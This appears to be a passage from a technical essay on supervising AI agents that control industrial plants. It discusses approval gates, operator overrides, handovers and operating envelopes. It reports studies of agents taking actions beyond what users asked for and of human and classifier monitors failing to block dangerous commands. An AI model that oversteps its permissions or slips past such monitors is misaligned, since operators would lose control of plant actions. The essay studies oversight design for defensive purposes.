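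A time-out can also pass the request to somebody else. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a template for publishing text in which a request goes to a manager if the reviewer neither approves nor rejects it in time. This is better than letting the request disappear, but in a plant both waits must fit within the time available to act.

Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform that connects language models to services such as email and databases. They detected a human approval step before an external action in only 167 of them, or 2.78 percent. In 68 percent, the model's output could reach an outside service without one. Many public templates are demonstrations, so working systems may have more approval steps. Few of these workflows could cause physical damage.

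### Five ways to arrange consent

Requiring approval for every plan is only one option. The table compares five arrangements for an agent that produces four plans an hour, each with five steps. It assumes that a step takes two minutes to review, a plan takes five, and requests queue as in the earlier formula. One plan in four is above the risk threshold, and the sample covers 5 percent of plans.

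| Arrangement | Delay | Review time per hour | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | About 6 min per step, 30 per plan | 40 min | The operator approves out of habit and loses sight of the whole plan |
| Approve the whole plan | About 7.5 min | 20 min | The operator misses a side effect, or conditions change before the later steps |
| Veto window | Length of the window | Up to 20 min | Nobody reads the notice, and the plan goes ahead |
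| Approve above a risk threshold | None for most plans, about 5.5 min for the rest | 5 min | The software rates a dangerous plan as low-risk |
| Sample afterwards | None | 1 min | The damage has already happened |

Approving each action separately doubles the work and adds half an hour of waiting to a 25-minute plan, though it seems the strictest option. It also splits information about the plan across several requests, so an operator might reasonably accept five cuts of 1 percent without considering whether the column should lose 5 percent of its feed.

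A veto window poses a difficulty known from air traffic control. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examines a proposed system in which aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and the controller manages the exceptions. Dekker and Woods put the system's rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers and called the result a dilemma. The column's operator faces a similar one. At the start of a ten-minute window the operator has little evidence against the plan, and by the time the evidence arrives there may be no time left to act on it. If a laboratory sample that could expose the bad thermometer takes 15 minutes, a ten-minute window is too short, however attentive the operator is.

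A risk threshold requires a definition of risk. *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a Manufacturing Today trade article that relies largely on software vendors, suggests sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. It opens with an agent that works all night and leaves a long queue of unexecuted recommendations for the morning. The three criteria are sensible, but the rating also depends on the state of the plant. For example, a 5 percent feed cut is routine on most days but expensive when the next unit is about to run out of methanol.

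Reviewing a sample of plans after they have been carried out takes little time, but it finds mistakes slowly. Suppose 1 percent of the agent's 96 plans a day contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees such a plan recognises the mistake 80 percent of the time. With a random 5 percent sample, the chance of catching any one bad plan is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. On average, the agent carries out 25 bad plans over 26 days before the reviewer finds one. A plant can find the mistake much sooner by choosing which plans to review. If the mistake makes the column depart from its predicted course, and reviewers look at half of all such departures, they find it after an average of 2.5 bad plans.

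### Pilots who approved the conflict

Human-factors researchers call an approval gate "management by consent". Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested it with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

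*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does it in an unexpected way. In the 2001 experiment, pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

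That result makes sense because people check whether the thing they asked for is there. On some aircraft, selecting a new runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, and a pilot who checks only the runway will miss the deletion. An operator might likewise confirm that the plan cuts the feed by 5 percent without noticing that it also switches the reflux controller to another mode.

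Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Fatigue from hundreds of requests is an unlikely explanation, since each pilot flew only eight scenarios. A plant could therefore have this problem even if it limits its agent to a few plans a shift. Their conclusions extend to any system that relies on an operator's consent, though pilots in a descent usually have less time than operators running a column.

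### Approval fatigue in software agents

The largest body of evidence on how people use approval gates now comes from programming. Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial or open-source agent systems use approval during operation. One task can produce dozens of prompts, and the paper describes the users as "OK-button machines".

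Users of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

The gap between 3 and 39 percent is the best available argument for requiring approval for plans instead of individual steps, but vigilance does not explain all of it. Programmers may reject a plan over a matter of taste, and people who ask for a plan first may be more careful to begin with. A 97 percent approval rate also does not prove that people have stopped reading, since it would be the right rate if 97 percent of the commands were harmless.

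To find out whether people were checking permission prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

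The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers blocked only six of those, which is more worrying than the averages. Putting a human reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have taken less care than usual because their own projects were not at risk. Still, a safety engineer would have been badly wrong to count the two checks as independent layers.

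Yan (2026) obtained a different result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second left the decision to a model, and a third wrote standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never). The third group's rules blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model.

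Human reviewers did at least as well as the model here, probably because more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Anthropic's test had one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. A plant is closer to Anthropic's test, because an agent that proposed bad plans a third of the time would not pass its trial.

The rule-writers failed for another reason, which is that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, sending most decisions back to themselves, and then approved the actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A plant whose rule for every difficult case is "ask the operator" postpones the decision until the operator has less time and less information than the engineers had when they wrote the rule.

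Asking for approval less often can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that, beyond some point, sending more actions for review lets more dangerous ones through. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's rates, suppose an agent makes 100 proposals in a shift, five of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous proposals among the first 50 reviewed and 5 percent after that. Reviewing all 100 catches 0.55 of the five on average. If a risk score can pick out 20 proposals that include four of the dangerous ones, reviewing only those catches 0.68 on average, even though the fifth never reaches the reviewer. Both arrangements catch far too few dangerous proposals to protect a plant.

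With experience, many users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of turns. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers who watch and interrupt also read approval requests less closely. If so, giving an operator both an approval gate and a stop button will add less protection than two independent safeguards would.

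These percentages don't belong in a plant's safety calculations, because programmers answer far more prompts than an operator would, can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and have no shift supervisor or formal qualification for the task. Two of the patterns probably do apply to operators, since laboratory studies of automation have found the same patterns for decades. People check less carefully after a long run of good proposals, and they are poor at finding a rare bad one.

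### Language models that plan for plants

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, built a planner of this kind for industrial equipment, dividing the work between several software agents. One monitors the process and requests a plan when a measurement leaves its limits. Another proposes an action, which is tested on a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment. A validator compares the result with the limits. If the action fails this check, a further agent writes the reasons for the failure into a new prompt and the planner tries again. When the allowed attempts run out, the design hands control to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator.

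In the first experiment, the planner had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a diagram of 4 to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, and averaged about two to four seconds. A small LLaMA model found one in only 30 percent of the largest diagrams, and often repeated routes the validator had already rejected. The task was easier than a real recovery because the diagram contained all the relevant information, and an ordinary search algorithm would solve it almost instantly.

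In the second experiment, the software had to hold steady the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. On the real equipment, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees and a PID controller 0.76. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for PID. The language model took 34 seconds on average, and in one case 73, to choose heater settings meant to last 30 seconds. While it worked, the heaters kept running on the old command, so the temperatures drifted from the planner's starting values and more rounds of correction were needed. Vyas and Mercangöz could pause the simulation while the model worked, but a plant's process can't be paused this way.

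The handover to an operator is the most interesting part of the design for oversight, but the experiments did not use it. When the attempts ran out, the software proceeded without handing over. It kept its last route in the first experiment and applied the best action it had found in the second. This does no harm with a diagram or a warm heater, but the experiments don't show whether an operator can do anything useful with a problem that arrives suddenly after the software has failed to solve it five times.

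Much stronger models than these now exist, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they would probably make fewer planning errors. They are less certain to solve the timing problem, because a model that reasons for longer may also take longer to answer.

Yuchen Xia's Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), connects language models to factory machines through digital twins, which give the model the equipment's current state and available operations. In one system, manager and operator agents read an event log and issue commands, guided by standard operating procedures. Xia reports that the prototypes produced mostly executable tasks and correct commands. Xia lists as limits the dependence on precise digital descriptions, the computing power required, and the continuing need for people in safety-critical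 conditions.

Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, let Claude Sonnet 4 run a real drill and a mobile robot. It completed all four test scenarios. In one, the user requested a hole size that was not in the table of drilling speeds, and the model prompted the user to choose another. In another scenario, the user wrote "stainless steel" where the table had "stainless", and the model corrected the name and continued. Both responses were reasonable, but the model decided when to consult the user, and a wrong guess about the material would have set the wrong drilling speed. A gate outside the model could require a person's confirmation whenever the model changes an input to a physical action.

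### Simulation as a check on plans

If people approve dangerous commands and miss side effects, a plant might do better to have a simulator check the plans. It can test every plan in seconds and does not get tired. It is also good at catching the side effects that the pilots missed, because it can list every setting a plan changes and compare the list with what the operator asked for.

The heater experiment is another reason why the predicted course that an operator sees at the gate should come from the simulator and never from the language model. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's own temperature forecast with the equations for the heater. After 30 seconds the forecast was 3.3 degrees too high, although the true temperature had risen by only about half a degree since the third second. Some of the model's calculations ignored heat losses, but the arithmetic was neatly set out,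 so a busy operator might well accept it. A simulator would expose the error at once.

But a simulator starts from the measured state of the plant. If the tray thermometer reads 85 °C when the tray is at 90 °C, the simulation will show the feed cut warming the tray as intended, and the plan will pass. The simulator may also overestimate how well the equipment performs. In the heater experiment, the PID controller's error on the real hardware was 3.6 times its error in the digital twin. Once engineers have measured this difference, they can allow for it with wider safety margins.

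The other gap is in knowing what people want. Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is essential because only the user knows the user's intentions, and that a model used as a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it judges. The mistakes made by Anthropic's classifier partly support their argument, though its results otherwise seem to contradict it. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

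This suggests that software should check what a plan will do, and people should decide whether the readings behind it are true and whether to carry it out. A simulator won't show that a technician is working on the reboiler or that a customer has agreed to take less pure methanol today. Anthropic's engineers also withheld the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that those explanations could not lead it to a bad decision, and the classifier did better without them. A plant's validator could likewise receive the proposed settings, the readings and the limits, but not the agent's explanations.

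The simulator can also help decide when to ask the operator. It can test the feed cut under two diagnoses, a richer feed and a thermometer that reads too low, rather than only the one the agent prefers. If the plan works in both cases, it can go ahead within its limits. If it works in only one, the operator is asked "Is the tray thermometer right?" and shown the temperature of the neighbouring tray. This question takes much less time to answer than a request to approve a 25-minute plan, and the answer depends on evidence that the agent did not choose.

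## Execution: overriding, taking over and stopping

Suppose the operator has approved the feed cut, and the agent has made two of its five reductions when a technician reports that the tray thermometer reads 5 °C too low. The screen shows 85 °C, but the tray is at its target of 90 °C. The plan is therefore wrong, and the temperature loop beneath it is wrongly opening the steam valve to warm the tray.

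The operator can intervene in several ways, and each one leaves a different part of the control system running.

| Intervention | On the column | What keeps running | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a set point | Lower the tray target to 85 °C | The temperature loop and the agent | The agent changes it back |
| Switch a loop to manual | Fix the steam valve at 40 percent | The other loops and the agent | Nothing corrects the next disturbance |
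| Narrow the agent's limits | Allow the feed to move by 1 percent at most | Everything, in a smaller range | The agent looks active but can do little |
| Disable the agent | Leave all set points at their last values | The PID loops | The last values may be bad ones |
| Trip the unit | Shut off steam and feed | The safety systems | The column has to start up again |

Here, disabling the agent would stop the remaining feed cuts but leave the worse problem, because the PID loop acts on the same false reading. Lowering the set point to 85 °C would hold the true temperature at 90 °C if the thermometer's error stays at exactly 5 degrees. Switching the loop to manual works whatever the error is, but the operator then has to adjust the steam for every change in the feed. The operator therefore needs quick access to the loops below the agent as well as a button to stop the agent itself.

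There is sometimes a middle course between carrying on and tripping. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes "safe parking", a method by Gandhi and Mhaskar that moves a disturbed process to an intermediate safe operating point. A distillation column can often be parked by returning all its condensed vapour to the top, with no feed entering and no product leaving. Engineers have to work out beforehand the parking point and which faults it suits, so the operator still has to handle unfamiliar combinations of faults.

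Engineers have also automated some of these interventions. In Ricker's 1996 control design for a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a test case, extra control loops cut production as the reactor pressure approaches its trip limit. Ricker described them as automated versions of what an operator would do in extreme conditions.

### What a safe handover needs

Controllers have memory, which makes handovers awkward. Suppose the operator has held the steam valve at 40 percent while technicians replaced the thermometer, and now wants the loop back in automatic. The tray is at 88 °C, so the error e is 2. A controller with proportional and integral terms computes

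u = b + K × e + I

where b is a fixed starting value and I is the accumulated integral term. Let b be 30 percent and K be 2 percent per degree. If I still holds 25 percent from before the repair, the first automatic command is 30 + 4 + 25 = 59 percent, and the valve jumps by 19 points at the moment of transfer.

The usual remedy is to reset the memory so that the first automatic command equals the last manual one. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents running a simulated chemical process, does this by setting

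I = u_manual − b − K × e

which gives 40 − 30 − 4 = 6 percent in this case, and the valve stays at 40. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The name covers only the first command. The tray is still 2 degrees too cold, so the integral term starts to grow and the valve opens further from there.

Model predictive control has the same difficulty. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, demonstrates it in a simulation that switches a plant to manual. If the controller doesn't receive the signal actually reaching the plant, it keeps calculating moves as if they were still being applied. An agent likewise needs to receive the set points actually in force. A neural network may have no integral term to reset, so the plant has to limit the first moves after a handover by other means, for example by ramping from the operator's last value.

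The operator should return loops to automatic from the bottom up. With the time constants used earlier, the steam-flow loop takes about 40 seconds to settle and the temperature loop nearly 7 minutes, so the operator should wait a little over 7 minutes in all before re-enabling the agent. Otherwise the agent will plan from temperatures that are still changing because of the handover.

Taking control from the machine is mechanically simpler, since the valve can stay where it is, but it is harder to know who has control and what state the equipment is in. The screen should show whether the operator, a loop or the agent is writing the value for each valve and set point, and since when. It should also show each valve's measured position next to the commanded one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open with no indication in the control room, and no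 instrument showed the coolant level in the reactor, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*. The operators who took over from the automation had a false picture of the plant.

Finally, whoever takes over needs a known state to aim for and the patience to wait until the process reaches it. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for plants that separate air into its component gases, where trainees can hand control to an automatic "safety supervisor". In one exercise, a trainee handed over while an analyser reading was climbing fast. The reading kept climbing because the process responds slowly, but the supervisor eventually brought conditions back to normal and returned control. A trainee who had taken control back during the climb would have interrupted the recovery. Because of the same delay, an operator who has overridden an agent may be tempted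 to make a second, larger correction. An on-screen curve showing the predicted response from the moment of takeover would help in both cases.

### The operator as the repair step

In the wind and solar example from Cámara and colleagues, the software has to choose between adding a computer automatically and asking an operator to do it, which is slower but adds more capacity. The automatic procedure adds capacity for 80 requests per second and has a 10-second window to show results. The operator's procedure adds capacity for 150 and has a 50-second window. If each took effect at the end of its window, the operator's procedure would have handled more extra requests in total after about 96 seconds.

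That assumes the operator succeeds. If the opportunity exists, meaning that an operator is on site and not busy, the chance of success is again willingness times capability. The full model calculates both from the operator's stress and training:

willingness = (10 − stress) / 10

capability = training / 3 if training is below 0.4, training itself from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 above 0.8

Stress is scored from 0 to 10 and training from 0 to 1. An operator with a stress score of 3 and a training score of 0.6 has a (1 − 3/10) × 0.6 = 42 percent chance of succeeding manually. If the manual attempt fails, the software falls back on the automatic procedure.

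Cámara and colleagues score each outcome by its total utility over 200 time steps, weighting performance at 0.8 and savings on computers at 0.2. They compare the automatic procedure with asking the operator for every combination of stress and training. The automatic procedure always scores 112.75, while asking the operator averages 114.66. Choosing the better option for each combination averages 118.17. Asking the operator is better in about 45 percent of combinations, but never when training is below 0.4 or stress is above 8.

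The paper reports an average improvement of 8.93, or 7.94 percent over the automatic approach and 7.81 percent over the manual one. Both percentages are too high because 8.93 is the average gap between the better and the worse option in each state, and no sensible system would always pick the worse option. The gain over always using the automatic procedure is 118.17 − 112.75 = 5.42, or 4.8 percent, and the gain over always asking the operator is 3.51, or 3.1 percent.

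The averages also imply that asking the operator scores about 12 points more than the automatic procedure when the operator is the better option, and about 6 points less when the operator is the worse one. These averages give equal weight to every combination of stress and training, whereas a real team might be mostly calm and well trained.

The training threshold depends heavily on the formula. Just below 0.4, the formula divides training by three, so a completely calm operator's chance of success drops from 40 percent to 13 percent. No real operators took part, and Cámara and colleagues left live experiments to future work. The study therefore demonstrates well how to calculate when to involve a person, but it provides no evidence of where the threshold lies.

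Another result would be dangerous to copy into a plant. At a stress level of 8, even the best-trained operator has only a 20 percent chance of success, yet the model can still select that operator. In the model, a failed attempt does little harm because the automatic procedure runs afterwards and always works. On the column, an operator who opens the wrong valve may leave the automatic system with a much harder problem than the original one.

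*Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, a later chapter by the same group (Camara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016), emphasizes that an operator's attention and ability vary over time, so the decision to involve that operator should vary too. A plant could approximate this without measuring stress by using the number of alarms an operator has yet to acknowledge, which it already tracks. It could then avoid assigning a delicate repair to someone with twenty unacknowledged alarms.

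### When the machine pushes back

In the Cámara model, the operator and the software always work towards the same result. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when an operator and software issue opposing commands.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, the sensor reading was wrong. MCAS could push the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released the switches. They could also cut the power to the tail's motor and move that part of the tail by hand with a wheel. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at the aircraft's speed the force of the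 air made the wheel very hard to turn. Both aircraft crashed within about a quarter of an hour of take-off, killing everyone on board.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that the designers gave MCAS no way to detect or resolve such a conflict. It treated every correction by the pilots as a new starting point. When two trained people repeatedly reverse the same command, that is strong evidence that the command is wrong, and probably better evidence than a reading from a single sensor.

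An agent on the column could do the same thing more slowly. It might cut the feed because a faulty thermometer makes a tray look cold. The operator restores the feed, but at the next update the thermometer still reads cold and the agent cuts the feed again. To prevent this, an operator's override should latch, so that the agent can't write to that setting until a person returns control of it. An override that expired after an hour would have the same flaw as MCAS, because the agent could then cut the feed again. A reminder after an hour is fine, as is a message that the agent still recommends a lower feed. As with a refused plan, the latch also has to cover other settings that would have the same effect, such as the reflux.

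The Ethiopian crew's difficulty with the wheel illustrates that switching off the automation helps only if the person can then do the job by hand under the conditions that made switching it off necessary. A plant should therefore test its manual steam valve at full load and high pressure, since a test with the column half empty is weak evidence that operators can work the valve under those conditions.

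Latching also keeps a mistaken operator in control. Interlocks and safety instrumented systems have to cover that case, and the override should not affect them.

### How often operators override

Overrides are routine in process plants. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller describe operators making hundreds of interventions in a shift, such as changing set points, switching modes, moving valves directly and changing MPC limits. Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, reports in *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* that each operator at one plant switched between automatic and manual about 65 times a day, or once every 22 minutes. The average at comparable plants was about 40, and the best quarter of plants had 10 or fewer.

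Several surveys have estimated how many loops are out of automatic control. Nash (2020), who runs a company that sells loop-monitoring software, compares data from 116 customer plants with a 1993 article by David Ender, which drew on projects at hundreds of plants. Desborough and Miller, who worked for Honeywell, another supplier, classified 26,000 PID loops around the year 2000. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats an estimate by Starr for a typical plant.

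| Survey | What it counted | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ender, 1993 | Not in the intended mode | Over 30% |
| Desborough and Miller | In manual, or output stuck at a limit, for over 30% of the record | 36% |
| Starr, 2015 | In manual | 30% |
| Nash | Outside the intended mode most of the time | 14% |

The surveys support a rough range of one loop in seven to one in three, but they don't establish a trend. Nash reads the drop from over 30 to 14 percent as real progress, and better control systems may well have contributed. But plants that buy monitoring software probably look after their loops better than most. The 36 percent also includes loops whose valves were fully open or closed, and some that are normally off, such as a bypass used only at start-up.

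Those figures cover simple loops. Desborough and Miller estimate that as many as 30 percent of MPC controllers are inoperative and that operators have neutralised a similar number by tightening the controllers' limits. *Switching off*, by the control consultant Boder, describes a large optimiser at an oil refinery that had stood idle for a long time. Over the months, operators had tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the software had nothing left to adjust. Boder has seen this more often than any other problem with such controllers.

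Operators can effectively disable a controller by tightening its limits, even though the screen still shows it as switched on. If they narrow the permitted range of two settings to a tenth each, the controller keeps only a hundredth of the combinations it had before. A plant that reports its agent as active 95 percent of the time should also report how much of its range the agent can use. Without the second figure, managers may credit the agent with the operators' results and never find out why the operators don't trust it.

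### Why they do it

Operators have some good reasons for taking over. Boder lists models that no longer match the process, limits the designers left out, and shifts that never received training. Nash adds that operators tend to take over critical loops near a limit, and that many say they feel safer when they are in control. Boder has also met operators who simply prefer to run the unit by hand, as some drivers dislike cruise control.

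Poor communication between shifts is another cause. Desborough and Miller describe a night operator who retunes a controller to maximise production. The day operator, who is trying to save energy, hasn't heard about the change. The controller keeps raising alarms, so the day operator switches it to manual, loses some of the energy saving and spends the rest of the shift making adjustments by hand. Both operators acted reasonably on what they knew. If the day operator had seen the change and the reason for it next to the controller's mode, restoring the old tuning would have been the obvious remedy.

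Some overrides are also due to poor displays. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) analysed how people run MPC systems and found that screens full of numbers, spread over several pages, gave poor support for monitoring, diagnosis and control. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary of the case, a typical controller keeps 20 to 30 variables within limits by adjusting 6 to 8 others. The table showing how each adjusted variable affects each controlled one can have 240 entries. A patent for the redesigned screens, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer, 2005), notes that engineers used this table often but operators generally did not.

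Their replacement is a small gauge for each variable. It shows the current value between the operator's limits, with the engineers' outer limits on either side. A symbol shows whether the controller is trying to raise or lower the value. This would make tightened limits visible at a glance. It would also help an operator who sees the reflux dropping for no apparent reason find out which limit the controller is working against before switching the controller off.

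Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, spent more than a week observing operators at over five refineries. They found that advanced control was either fully on or fully off, and that operators typically switched it off and ran the unit by hand when something abnormal happened. This is a bad moment for a handover because the controller raises profit by holding the process close to several limits at once, which leaves the operator little margin. Long periods of automatic running may also have weakened the operator's manual skills. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, warns that model predictive control (MPC) is not designed for abnormal situations and that operators still need to know the process.

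Two changes would make these handovers less abrupt. The operator should be able to take back one setting, such as the steam, while the agent keeps the others. Boder notes that some MPC packages already allow engineers to divide a large controller into parts. If there is time, the agent could also move the process away from its limits before it hands over. Losing a little profit for ten minutes is better than handing a tired operator a column that is close to flooding.

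### When an override helps and when it harms

The best example of a useful override in the refinery study is a trick that operators call a "foolie". A catalytic cracker turns heavy oil into lighter products by mixing it with hot catalyst. A control loop measures the temperature and adds more hot catalyst when it falls. In the incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a blower fault removed half of the combustion air. The temperature fell, and the loop would normally have added catalyst, which would have worsened the imbalance and lowered the temperature further. The operator's only remedy, which the plant's official procedure recommended, was to give the loop an abnormally low set point so that the fall in temperature would not trigger a correction.

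The override worked because the operator knew something the loop could not measure. The loop relied on a steady air supply, and the supply was no longer steady. An agent with an air-flow measurement might have handled the fault, but every agent will rely on some condition that it does not measure.

At Three Mile Island the automation responded correctly, but the operators overrode an emergency pump because they wrongly believed that the relief valve was closed and that there was too much water in the system. They discounted readings from other gauges that contradicted this belief. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators started up a unit with its level control in manual, although the procedure said that only automatic control could manage the level at that stage. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 170, as Control Global's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better than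 Humans?* recounts. The manual start was one of several errors, and the article suggests that poor vigilance or a badly designed control system may have caused them. The accident is also a reason to avoid unnecessary trips, since each one leads to another start-up.

Even good operators will often be wrong when they override a good agent. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. The operator overrides 80 percent of the wrong ones and only 5 percent of the right ones. That makes 16 useful overrides and 49 needless ones, so three out of four overrides are mistakes. Overriding is still worthwhile if letting a bad action through does more than about three times as much harm as a needless override. Holding the feed steady for ten minutes easily meets that condition, but switching off emergency cooling does not, because doing so needlessly could destroy the plant.

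Control systems should therefore make some overrides much easier than others. Stopping an agent or holding a setting should take one action and no explanation. Large moves in a risky direction should require confirmation, because people make simple slips. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an operator who typed 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening. The control system made the change at once, and even an immediate correction can't recover material that has already gone through the valve. Such a mistake can upset a unit for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A prompt such as "from 5 to 99 percent?" would catch most of these slips, and it would appear too rarely for operators to get used to confirming it without reading.

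Control engineers disagree about whether to let operators change an advanced controller's limits. Boder describes a minority of sites that lock most of the limits and leave operators little more than an on/off switch. Operators then can't disable the controller quietly, and engineers have to deal with whatever made operators switch it off. But good operators can't use their judgement, and in an upset they may have to give up the whole controller to change one limit. Letting operators tighten limits freely, but recording each change and showing it to the next shift, would solve most of the problem with less risk.

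Records are useful only if somebody discusses them with the people involved. At one refinery, a procedure called for closing a valve gradually over half an hour. An operator might instead close it in two large steps a few minutes apart and not connect this with the upset that followed. The trainer told Krebsbach and Musliner that nobody raised such mistakes with the operator, for fear of causing offence. An engineer reviewing overrides of an agent could begin by asking what the operator had noticed that the agent had not detected. This is easier to ask about than a mistake, and when the operator was right, the answer shows which measurement the agent lacks.

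## Knowledge: limits set by people and enforced by machines

An override corrects a single action, while a change to an agent's goals, models or limits affects every later action that depends on them. An agent that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 3,500 hours, roughly two full-time jobs. If two engineers each spend a day on one of the agent's limits, their time averages about half a second per decision over the year, and they can consult the drawings and plant records as they work.

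### What the agent works from

For the methanol column, the knowledge in MAPE-K includes the goals and their weights, the process model, the limits, and the permissions that determine which settings the agent may write. With a learning agent, it also includes the trained network. Engineers can edit a price or a limit directly, but can change a trained network only by retraining it with different data or a different reward.

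Small edits can reverse an agent's decisions. Suppose an extra half tonne of steam an hour would recover 30 kg of methanol from the column's waste water. At $400 a tonne, the methanol is worth $12. If steam costs $20 a tonne, the agent spends $10 an hour on the extra steam and recovers the methanol. If somebody updates the steam price to $30, the extra steam costs $15 an hour, and the agent leaves the methanol in the waste water from then on.

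In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) list the 162 pieces of knowledge they assembled for an agent on a real air-drying plant. Only 42 are measurements and set points, and another 34 are assumptions. One assumption, an atmospheric pressure of 1013 hPa, is used to calculate four quantities. Another, that two flow sensors then awaiting a check can be trusted, is used to calculate six. If the check shows that a sensor is wrong, engineers know which figures to recompute.

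The agent, a language model, received most of this knowledge as text in its prompt. The models that Joo and Kim tested avoided the most tempting misreading of the plant's data about 20 percentage points more often when they had this text. The models used lessons from past incidents when the prompt contained them, but seldom when they had to find them in the operating journal with a search tool. After an upset, then, somebody has to add the lesson to the text the agent always receives. The added text may influence thousands of decisions, so it needs as much review as a new limit.

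The way a status report presents information can affect whether a model takes the necessary action. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, the report first showed the set point for product grade next to the measured value. The main model, Claude Sonnet-5, switched on the necessary control loops in six of nine runs. In the other three, the product stayed 13.6 mole percent off target. When the report also stated the gap between the two values, the model switched the loops on in all nine runs, with no change to the model or its instructions.

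### Writing an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of limits within which an agent may act without asking for approval. Engineers can usually start from existing limits. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires plants with highly hazardous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. An agent's envelope should lie well inside those limits. The table shows an example for the methanol column, with feed and reflux as percentages of normal.

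| Variable | Agent acts alone | Agent asks the operator | Conventional controller takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray temperature set point | 88 to 92 °C, by 0.5 °C at a time and 1 °C an hour | 86 to 88 °C or 92 to 94 °C | Tray below 82 °C or above 96 °C |
| Feed | 90 to 110%, by 1% at a time and 5% an hour | 70 to 90% | No valid flow reading for two minutes |
| Reflux | 90 to 110%, by 2% at a time and 6% an hour | 80 to 90% | No valid flow reading for two minutes |
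| Vapour at the top | Forecast up to 106 kmol an hour | Forecast above 106 | Measured above 107 |
| Steam valve, loop tuning, trip limits | Never | Never | Any attempt to change them |

The agent may change only the variables on the list. If engineers later add a setting to the control system, the agent cannot change it until someone adds it to the list.

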